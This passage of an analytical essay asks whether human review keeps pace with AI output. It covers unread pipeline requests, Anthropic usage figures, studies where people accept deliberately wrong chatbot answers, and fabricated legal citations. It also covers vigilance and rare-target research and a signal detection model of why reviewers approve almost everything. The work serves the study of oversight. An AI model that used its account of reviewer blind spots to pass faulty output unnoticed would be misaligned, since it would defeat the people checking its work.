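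| Scheduled request | The clinic's software translates letters at nine each evening | Whoever wrote the letters | An engineer, months earlier |
| Request triggered by a stranger | A complaint arrives and software drafts a reply | The customer | The customer |

The clerk knows which letter is going to the model, why, and when. An employee who opens an email to read it may not know that the click also sent its text to a model. It would be odd to say that an employee controls an AI system without being aware of it.

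The engineer who schedules the translations at least knows what sort of letter the program will send. With triggered requests, people outside the organisation determine both the number and the content. If the marketplace sells a faulty heater, complaints and the requests they trigger may triple overnight, although nobody at the marketplace has done anything new.

Requests can even be triggered by messages that no person wrote. If the customer's mail software automatically answers the marketplace's automatic reply, that answer triggers another request, and the two systems can continue until somebody notices. At one exchange a minute, a single complaint would lead to 1,440 replies in a day.

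How directly a request follows from something a person did is a poor guide to whether anyone reads the output. A customer who complains will probably read the automatic reply closely, although they cannot correct the system that sent it. But a person who types a prompt can start a long run of requests whose outputs they never see.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, one typed prompt can produce a whole blog post or article. Anthropic's June 2026 usage report compared sessions that produced such posts. The median session had a single human prompt in Claude Code, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and in Cowork, another Anthropic product. The requests behind the posts were similar, so the difference seems to come largely from how people work with each product.

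Anthropic also had a classifier rate how much decision-making people left to the model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. Claude Code more often runs on the company's most capable models, which could explain part of the gap, but it still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet. If the product matters more than the model, the companies that design these products strongly influence how often a person acts during a piece of work.

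A person may have read an article even if the session that produced it contains only one human prompt. A writer could give one instruction, then open the finished article in a text editor and rewrite half of it by hand. But the writer probably hasn't read the model's intermediate output.

People who start their agents' work themselves can still fall behind in reading it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow and by monitoring whole pipelines. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most employers, so these figures better indicate where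 other companies may be heading than where they are now. If the work were important enough, an employer could choose to have employees spend half the week reading it, but no employer could have people review all of the marketplace's 365 million labels.

### What Anthropic's usage reports measure

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and businesses use Claude, gives unusually detailed public figures on how much work API customers delegate. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) examined a million API records from August 2025, each a single prompt and response. They found that 77% followed automation patterns and 12% augmentation patterns. Conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, were split almost evenly between the two.

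Claude itself does the sorting, by comparing each record with five patterns of use. Two count as automation:

- Directive: the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and gives Claude feedback as needed.

The other three count as augmentation:

- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on something together.
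- Validation: the user asks Claude for comments on the user's own work.

Some records match none of the five, which is why the two shares for August 2025 add up to 89%.

In November 2025, automation accounted for about three-quarters of API records, almost unchanged, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report. Directive use alone made up 64%, twice the share on Claude.ai. The March 2026 report, based on a week in February, found that automation had "decreased sharply" among API records, while augmentation had increased slightly.

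Automation fell much more than augmentation rose, so the share of records that fit neither category must have grown. A likely reason is the spread of Claude Code, whose traffic is included in the API sample, according to a footnote in the same Anthropic report. Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller API calls, and a fragment such as a search through one file may not fit any of the five patterns. If so, the fall in automation comes mostly from how software divides up its work and has little to do with how many people are watching.

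Other findings in the March report suggest more delegation. Two kinds of API work had at least doubled their share of the sample in three months: sales outreach (including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them) and automated trading (including monitoring markets and proposing investments). The June report, Anthropic's latest update to the index, focuses on what people get from their sessions and how they feel about AI at work.

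None of these percentages measures how many outputs go unread. The classifier's only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it can't detect whether anyone reads the output afterwards. "Translate this document" counts as directive whether a bilingual nurse then checks the translation against the original or it goes straight to the patient. Appel and colleagues write that API output flows directly to "end users or downstream systems", and an end user may read it carefully. The 77% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of outputs that nobody reads.

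People are also harder to detect in API data because, according to Anthropic, each request arrives separately, with nothing linking it to earlier exchanges. If someone using another company's chat app built on Claude asks for a letter and then for corrections, Anthropic's sample may contain only one of those requests. That request could look like a plain instruction even though a person was reading and correcting the drafts. On Claude.ai the unit is a whole conversation, so comparing 77% with about half also means comparing single requests with whole conversations.

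The choice of classifier matters too, though less. When Appel and colleagues ran the same Claude.ai conversations through an older version of Claude, the automation share was 45% rather than 49%.

The weekly pattern in API traffic is weak, indirect evidence that people are closely involved in some of it. In its June report, Anthropic found that the share of chat and Cowork conversations about personal matters rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that API traffic has a similar weekly pattern from a lower starting point. A job that runs every night wouldn't create this pattern, but business software that is idle at weekends would, because personal requests would then make up more of the remaining traffic.

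Augmentation is just as easy to over-interpret, because a conversation can count as augmentation without anyone checking the answer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, a trade-press article, covers the January report, in which 52% of Claude.ai conversations counted as augmentation. That category includes "learning", which covers someone who asks Claude whether two medicines are safe to take together and simply believes the answer. The headline is also based on the chat figure, although about three-quarters of the API records in the same report counted as automation.

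Two less quoted figures from January are more worrying for oversight. Claude judged that it had completed the task successfully in 67% of Claude.ai conversations but only 49% of API records. Anthropic suggests that chat users may do better because they can clarify what they want and correct mistakes as they go. A model's assessment of its own success is a rough measure, and a record taken from the middle of a longer job may look like a failure only because the job wasn't finished. If the gap is real, though, API outputs need correction more often and are less likely to have a person correcting them.

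### Whether setting up a pipeline starts every request in it

People who think that starting a job means controlling it can accept all of this and still reply that a person is behind every request. The analyst scheduled the nightly job, and none of the 745 million requests would have gone out otherwise, so the analyst initiated all of them.

This is correct as a claim about cause. It also helps assign responsibility, as it did with the clinic's clerk, because neither the analyst nor the company can disown a label just because software sent the request.

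People accept the same reasoning about money. Someone who sets up a standing order for £800 rent on the first of each month has authorised every payment, including those that leave the account while they are asleep. But that person knew the amount and the recipient from the start. With a direct debit, the recipient can change the amount, so the British scheme requires companies to give notice of a change and banks to refund payments taken in error. The complaints job is much more like a direct debit, because customers determine how many requests there are and what each contains, but it has no equivalent of notice or refunds unless somebody builds one.

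The defence is harder to sustain when it comes to stopping the work. A clerk who types each prompt can end the work by doing nothing, but the analyst's scheduled job keeps running until someone stops it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the analyst was a gate once, when setting up the schedule, and has since been at most a switch. If the schedule began in January and the analyst leaves the company at the end of March, the job will classify another 275 million complaints by the end of the year. The analyst who started those requests can no longer stop them, and perhaps nobody still at the company knows how.

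The analyst's knowledge also goes out of date. The 12 categories suited the products the marketplace sold in January. By summer it may sell baby food, with no category for complaints that a child became ill, and the provider may have replaced the model the analyst tested. The original decision still causes each request, but the analyst made it about a different model and different complaints.

Triggered requests raise another problem, because two people can claim to have started each one. The analyst set up the software, and the customer sent the complaint that triggered it. If starting a request is enough to control it, both of them controlled the request about the smoking heater. Yet neither could have corrected the label, because the analyst never saw the complaint and the customer never saw the label.

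A company can bring the starting act closer to the requests without reading them all. It could make the schedule expire each month unless someone reads 300 randomly chosen labels and renews it. Someone would then act 12 times a year instead of once and read 3,600 labels, fewer than the analyst read in the first 20 working days. This would take about two and a half hours a month, and whoever renewed the job would be deciding about the current model and current complaints. If all 300 labels were correct, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 wrong labels a night. The company could also make the software pause when complaints in any category jump, so that a person looks at some of them before the replies go out. That would help if 5,000 customers wrote in about smoking heaters and the model labelled all their complaints "late delivery", but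 not if only one customer did.

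## Whether people check AI outputs before acting on them

An employee who never sees a complaint can't notice that a model has mislabelled it, but someone who types a question into a chat window does see the answer. The argument that review keeps pace with volume depends on chat users usually checking those answers. Nobody has measured how often they do so across ordinary use. The evidence comes from surveys, records of what people do on their screens, and experiments in which researchers made the AI give wrong answers.

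### What workers report

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so only rarely and 42% who had done so sometimes or more often. In answer to a separate question, 56% said they verify the accuracy of AI output always or most of the time before using it.

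These results are compatible, because a person can usually check outputs but sometimes skip the check. They count people rather than outputs, so they don't measure what share of outputs goes unchecked. Someone who skipped one check all year and someone who skips 50 a day both belong to the 66%. The share also varies between countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG put it at 78% in China, and their Australian summary put it at 57%. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers suspect employees understated their careless use.

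In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to each describe three specific times they had done so. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

That figure covers more than checking, because Lee and colleagues also counted careful prompting as critical thinking. When participants described how they inspected outputs, 125 mentioned clear criteria, such as whether code ran without errors, and 114 mentioned comparing the output with outside sources. Only 23 mentioned looking up the references the AI had given. The participants also chose their own examples after the researchers had shown them what critical thinking with AI might involve, so their everyday rate may well be lower.

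People who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Thinking less critically could be sensible if people trust AI most on tasks it does well. A survey can't show whether they do, because it doesn't record whether the outputs were right.

### What people do once the answer is on the screen

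Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. Nearly nine in ten summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

Searchers may have good reasons not to click. Many questions are too trivial to check, and a searcher can compare the summary with the results beneath it without opening any of them. People who saw a summary clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits. Including clicks on links in the summary, the figure is 9%, and not all of those clicks were necessarily made to check the summary. On pages without a summary, the figure is 15%. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows summaries more often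 for searches phrased as questions, and a line or two of text can answer many of those.

Pew's data show that a list of sources beneath an answer is very weak evidence that anyone has looked at them. Such a list may even discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports how often users question Claude's answers in chat, based on nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less*, 12.3% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users gave fuller instructions in these conversations and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points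 less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context.

These differences are small, and they don't include any checking users did outside the chat. The Decoder also reports that 85.7% of conversations showed signs of gradual refinement, and that users who refined their requests questioned Claude's reasoning far more often than users who didn't. But refining a request doesn't always involve checking the output, since a user may only want a friendlier tone.

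Programming leaves a better record, because programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the main version. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests in each quarter. It compared the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI use, with the nine months to June 2026.

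The share of pull requests that another person reviewed stayed fairly steady. It remained at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI use and was typically eight points lower where they did, but that gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor. The exception was 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter, which suggests automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, down from about half in early 2024. The figure was about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

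Reviewers also commented less per line of code. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the amount of code that a regular contributor submitted rose to a median of 2.83 times its earlier level. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.46 gives 1.3, so the number of comments per contributor may have risen a little. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover slightly different groups, but it suggests that reviewers were commenting about as much as before while spreading their comments over far more code.

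A colleague's review is a second check, and these figures don't show how carefully the person who prompted the AI had read the code. Some staff at the leading AI companies say they have largely stopped reading it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two remarks don't show how common this is, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

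### Experiments with wrong answers

Clicks and comments don't show whether an AI output needed checking. Experimenters can address this by deliberately giving people wrong outputs and counting how often they notice.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the pair would cost $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Participants could consult a chatbot on the same page, and on randomly chosen puzzles, hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident explanation.

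Shaw and Nave's first experiment had 359 participants, and those with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Checking an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes seconds, because it only requires adding two prices, so the effort of checking can't explain much of the result.

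Following a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone failed to check it, however. Participants without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who had it probably worked through a puzzle, made the same mistake and felt reassured. Suppose that people review a share r of wrong answers and miss a fraction m of the ones they review. They then catch

r × (1 − m).

In the experiment, people caught about 20% of the errors. That could mean that everyone checked and missed four errors in five, or that only one person in five checked and missed nothing. People who rely on the answers are equally badly off in both cases, but more checking would help only in the second.

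The chatbot also made participants more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

People who can't check an AI's answer can still decline to use it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and picked details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined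 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a search summary, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%.

One of the experiments also measured confidence. With AI available, participants' average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of questions they answered correctly fell from 28% to 10%. The clinic's clerk, who knows no Portuguese, is in a similar position. Without a translation, the clerk knows they can't write to the patient, but once fluent Portuguese appears on the screen, it may be much easier to forget that nobody present can judge it.

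Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI would get wrong, and Shaw and Nave programmed errors into theirs, so neither set of experiments can show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, where most answers may be right. Both measure how people respond when the AI is wrong, which is when review matters.

Both teams also tried to make people more careful. Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. Marcoccia and colleagues gave some participants 10 cents for a correct answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one. The table gives the share of correct answers.

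| Experiment | Condition | Without AI | With AI giving wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | No reward | 42% | 31% |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | Money and feedback | 64% | 46% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | No reward | 28% | 10% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | Money | 33% | 17% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | No reward | 28% | 11% |
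| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | Money | 27% | 16% |

Rewards helped people reject wrong AI advice, but that advice still lowered their accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers when they were given financial rewards and feedback, up from 20%. But the same rewards also improved accuracy without AI by about half, so wrong advice still made participants miss more than a quarter of the questions they would otherwise have got right. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people with money at stake asked the AI for advice less often, which probably explains part of their improvement.

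Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so it's unclear from their result which of the two mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before giving a final answer. For some participants the assistant always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one.

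When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive. People tended to start with high trust and lowered it only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

In ordinary work that evidence often arrives late or never. A clerk at the clinic who had sent 200 letters without hearing of a problem might well trust the model more, although the silence would be very weak evidence that the letters were correct.

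### Invented citations

Some unchecked outputs have caused public embarrassment. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings, which held several hundred cases by the end of 2025.

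In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors after the government published the report.

Cases like these can't tell anyone how often people fail to check. Let N be the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, u the share whose citations they leave unchecked, e the share of those that contain an invented citation, and d the share of the resulting errors that a court discovers and a database records. The number of recorded cases is

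N × u × e × d.

The same number of recorded cases can result from very different rates of unchecked filings. Five hundred cases could come from 100,000 filings if 10% went unchecked, 10% of those contained fabricated material, and half of the filings with fabrications were discovered. They could also come from a million filings if half went unchecked, 1% of those contained fabricated material, and a tenth of the filings with fabrications were discovered. A rise in recorded cases could mean that lawyers are getting more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges have started looking for fabrications.

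The database also over-represents errors that are easy to find. An opposing lawyer can search for a decision and discover that it doesn't exist, but a subtly wrong summary of a real decision may go unnoticed. Because the errors were so easy to find, the cases are hard to reconcile with the expectation that people check whenever it matters. The stakes were high, a few minutes' searching would have exposed the mistake, and the people responsible were professionally trained to do this kind of search.

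### Whether people check when it matters

Low average checking rates, such as Pew's 1%, are weak evidence of poor judgment by themselves, because sensible people may check selectively. Suppose an office worker makes 100 requests a week, and only ten of the outputs could do any harm. If the worker checks nine of those ten and 18 of the other 90, the overall rate is 27%. That rate would look careless in a survey, but only one potentially harmful output would go unchecked.

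Some evidence supports this reply. Lee and colleagues' participants said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes, and several described taking more care over matters such as medical symptoms. They reported less critical thinking in routine or low-stakes work, and Microsoft Research likewise suggests that people may review outputs less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. People also notice some errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones. Even ten cents per question made Marcoccia and colleagues' participants somewhat more cautious.

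But to check selectively, people have to know which outputs are likely to be wrong, and Jones and colleagues' participants could not work that out without feedback. Mitchell and colleagues report that users mistake a fluent style for accuracy, and that experienced developers assume code is correct once it passes its tests. A polished document may therefore get less scrutiny than a clumsy one with the same errors. Requesters can also misjudge the stakes when they don't know how others will use an output.

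More time may not stop people from following wrong AI answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people who had no time limit. The deadline made people worse at the puzzles, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

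Knowledge and reasoning ability seem to help. Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to. Jones and colleagues found that assistants were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only if participants had been very confident in their original answer. In most other cases, both kinds of argument worked about equally well.

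However, Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too heavily on AI, especially just outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. People have most reason to ask for help with work they can't do well themselves, which is also the work they are least able to check. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that they will also put less effort into checking if they are confident in the AI.

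Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies submit to "comprehension audits", which would test whether staff understand what AI has produced for them. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research or software, which may have involved hundreds of AI agents, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would have to explain how it was designed, what it does and how it fails, without using AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work until somebody could.

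Auditors would examine only a sample, so they too would find common failures more easily than rare ones. For a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, a company would need 17 randomly chosen audits if a quarter of its projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to encourage care, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them. Their proposal has no track record yet, and a team could pass an audit by understanding its project well without having read every line.

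A much smaller version might work at the clinic. Before each letter goes out, a supervisor could ask the clerk what instructions for the patient are in the translation. A clerk who had read only the English original could repeat the instructions in it, but would have to admit not knowing whether the Portuguese matched.

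## How well reviewers spot rare faults in a long stream

Suppose the clinic hires a second bilingual nurse just to compare translations with their originals and hold back any that contain a serious error. Unlike the clerk, this nurse knows Portuguese and can work without rushing. But if one letter in 1,000 has a serious error, a nurse who spends five minutes on each will see one about every ten working days. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the Second World War, mostly with radar displays, X-ray images and simple shapes. They have found that people miss more targets the longer they keep watch, and many more when targets are rare.

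### Mackworth's clock test

The longer British aircrews watched their radar for German submarines, the fewer of the submarines' blips they noticed, even though the crews were well trained and motivated. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then built a laboratory version of the task.

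*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the "Clock Test", which Mackworth published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step each second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

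Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more gradually until the end of the two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later studies, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

People who took the break recovered fully. Another group listened for a telephone while they watched. After an hour they received a message encouraging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, because *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

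The nurse's ability to spot faults may decline less than a radar operator's. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that the loss was small when the signal was static, such as a spot of light. He attributed the larger losses with moving displays partly to tired eyes. A letter also stays in place, so a nurse whose mind drifts for ten seconds can reread the line, whereas a radar operator can't go back to a missed blip.

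### Exhaustion or boredom

Researchers still disagree about why performance falls. Some think watching uses up a limited supply of attention. Others think the work is so dull that people's minds wander or they deliberately ease off.

A break would help whether the cause is boredom or exhaustion. The telephone call is better evidence for boredom, because it revived people without resting them. The pace of the task is better evidence for exhaustion, because the decline tends to be steeper when events come faster. Making the task more complex has produced conflicting results. In one experiment, people who monitored three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. In others, people who monitored between six and 36 sources declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation is partly true and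 that several causes often operate together.

Whether the nurse is exhausted or bored affects how the clinic should arrange the work. An exhausted nurse needs rest, but a bored one might do just as well answering patients' calls for an hour.

Researchers also disagree about what gets worse. People may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from something harmless. They may also adopt a stricter criterion, requiring stronger evidence before they report anything. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them.

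Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion. They argued that people make almost no false alarms in many experiments, so the number can hardly fall further. If people become more reluctant to respond, only their correct detections will drop, which will look like a loss of sensitivity. To test this, the researchers showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to any four-legged creature. Most of the other words named everyday objects, but one group also saw creatures without four legs, which were tempting enough to produce false alarms. The researchers compared responses to the two kinds of creature and found that people had become more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two kinds apart.

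Klein and Feltmate object to dismissing sensitivity loss altogether. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the latest studies, which use a method designed to separate these causes, have found robust evidence only for greater reluctance and lapses of attention. If the same holds for translations, the nurse will still recognize a bad letter at four in the afternoon if she reads it carefully, but she will read fewer letters carefully and be more reluctant to stop a bad one.

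### When targets are rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search simulated baggage images for hidden targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Radiology is a better guide to how people review text than Mackworth's clock, a vigilance experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments come and go, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until he or she moves on. A translation also stays in front of the person checking it until they move on.

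Experts also miss more faults when faults are rare. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe compared how radiologists read the same breast X-rays in ordinary clinical work and in a set where cancer was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% when cancer was common. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

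Airport security officers also miss rare items more often than common ones, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The best evidence on extremely rare items comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in X-rayed bags. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from the game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

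The players weren't professional screeners, but the result suggests that how rare each kind of target is matters, as well as how rare targets are overall. That is a problem for anyone who checks AI text. A nurse might find something to correct in one letter out of 20, usually a clumsy phrase, and still be poorly prepared to spot a changed number that turns up in one letter out of 10,000.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Becker and colleagues used an eye tracker to separate some of these causes. In ordinary blocks of trials, participants missed 32% of the targets. Their eyes never landed on the target in 18% of the trials that had one, which accounts for more than half of the misses. Someone reading text can make the same error by skimming past the line with the dose.

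Reviewers also miss rare faults when their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses to this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people from the general public. Habit causes some errors too. After pressing "no target" a hundred times in a row, a person may press it again before noticing that this image is different. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a motor response bias.

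### Why an ideal reviewer approves almost everything

Reviewers miss rare faults partly through carelessness, but even a perfectly rational reviewer will miss most faults if they are rare enough and the reviewer treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. This result comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to analyse decisions made on uncertain evidence.

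The theory represents a reviewer's impression of how faulty an output seems as a number, x. The values of x for sound outputs form a bell curve centred on 0, and those for faulty outputs form one centred on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer learns nothing from reading the output, whereas at 4 the curves hardly overlap.

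The reviewer flags an output when x is above some criterion c. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

share of faults caught = Φ(d′ − c),

share of sound outputs wrongly flagged = Φ(−c).

A lower criterion catches more faults but also flags more sound outputs. To find the best one, let p be the prevalence of faults, M the cost of missing a fault and F the cost of flagging a sound output. The reviewer should flag an output when the expected cost of approving it is greater than the expected cost of flagging it. By Bayes' rule, this happens when the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that impression is from a faulty output than from a sound one, exceeds

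β = [(1 − p)/p] × [F/M].

For these two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting it equal to β gives the criterion:

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats the two mistakes as equally bad catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the faults when half of the outputs are faulty, because β and c are both 1. If 1% are faulty, β rises to 99 and c to about 3.3, so with the same d′ the reviewer catches only Φ(−1.3), or about 10%.

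An example with 10,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, shows why this is rational. The strict reviewer catches about ten faults, misses about 90 and wrongly flags about five sound outputs, for a total of 95 mistakes. A reviewer who kept the old criterion would catch 84 faults but wrongly flag about 1,570 sound outputs, for a total of nearly 1,590 mistakes. Someone who approved everything unread would make 100 mistakes, only five more than the strict reviewer, who spends 83 hours reading at 30 seconds an output.

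The results change if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The table applies the same formula to the same 10,000 outputs, again with a d′ of 2.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Faults caught, out of 100 | Sound outputs flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 5 |
| 10 times | 44 | 160 |
| 100 times | 84 | 1,580 |
| 1,000 times | 98 | 5,560 |

At the clinic, a false alarm takes up perhaps ten minutes of the nurse's time, while a missed dosing error could cancel an operation or cause a dangerous bleed. The patient would want the nurse to use the third or fourth row. But the consequences for the nurse may be quite different. Colleagues complain about a delayed letter the same afternoon, while the nurse may learn of a missed error weeks later or never. If this makes the two mistakes feel about equally bad to the nurse, it is sensible for the nurse to use the first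 row.

Real searchers are less extreme than the ideal reviewer in the first row. The people in the 2005 experiment still found 70% of the targets at 1% prevalence. Their task may have been easier than a d′ of 2 implies, and they may have considered a miss worse than a false alarm. They still moved in the direction the theory predicts, as other searchers do. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms, as a stricter criterion would.

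The theory may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. People often begin a watch expecting more targets than they will get, and respond too often. As they learn the true rate, they respond less, so they detect fewer targets even if they aren't tired. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation.

At 1% prevalence and equal costs, raising sensitivity (d′) from 2 to 3 increases the share of faults caught from 10% to 49%, and raising it to 4 increases the share to 80%. A nurse who can compare the translation with the English original will have a higher d′ than one who reads only the Portuguese. The clerk, who can't read Portuguese, has a d′ of zero. The clerk's likelihood ratio is always 1, below the threshold of 99, so the best policy under equal costs is to approve every letter without reading it.

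Automated screening raises the share of harmful outputs among those that people read, but possibly not by enough. If one output in a million is harmful, only about one in every 4,800 outputs flagged by a screen like Anthropic's would be harmful. With a d′ of 2, readers would need to treat a miss as 4,800 times as bad as a false alarm to have an 84% chance of recognising each harmful output, and they would also pick out about 16% of the harmless ones. If they treated the two mistakes as equally bad, their chance of recognising each harmful output would be below one in 1,000.

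### Tests with text and AI outputs

Most of this evidence comes from people searching pictures, and faults in text could be easier or harder to spot. A reader doesn't have to hunt for a faint shape, but often has to compare a sentence with a source or notice that something is missing.

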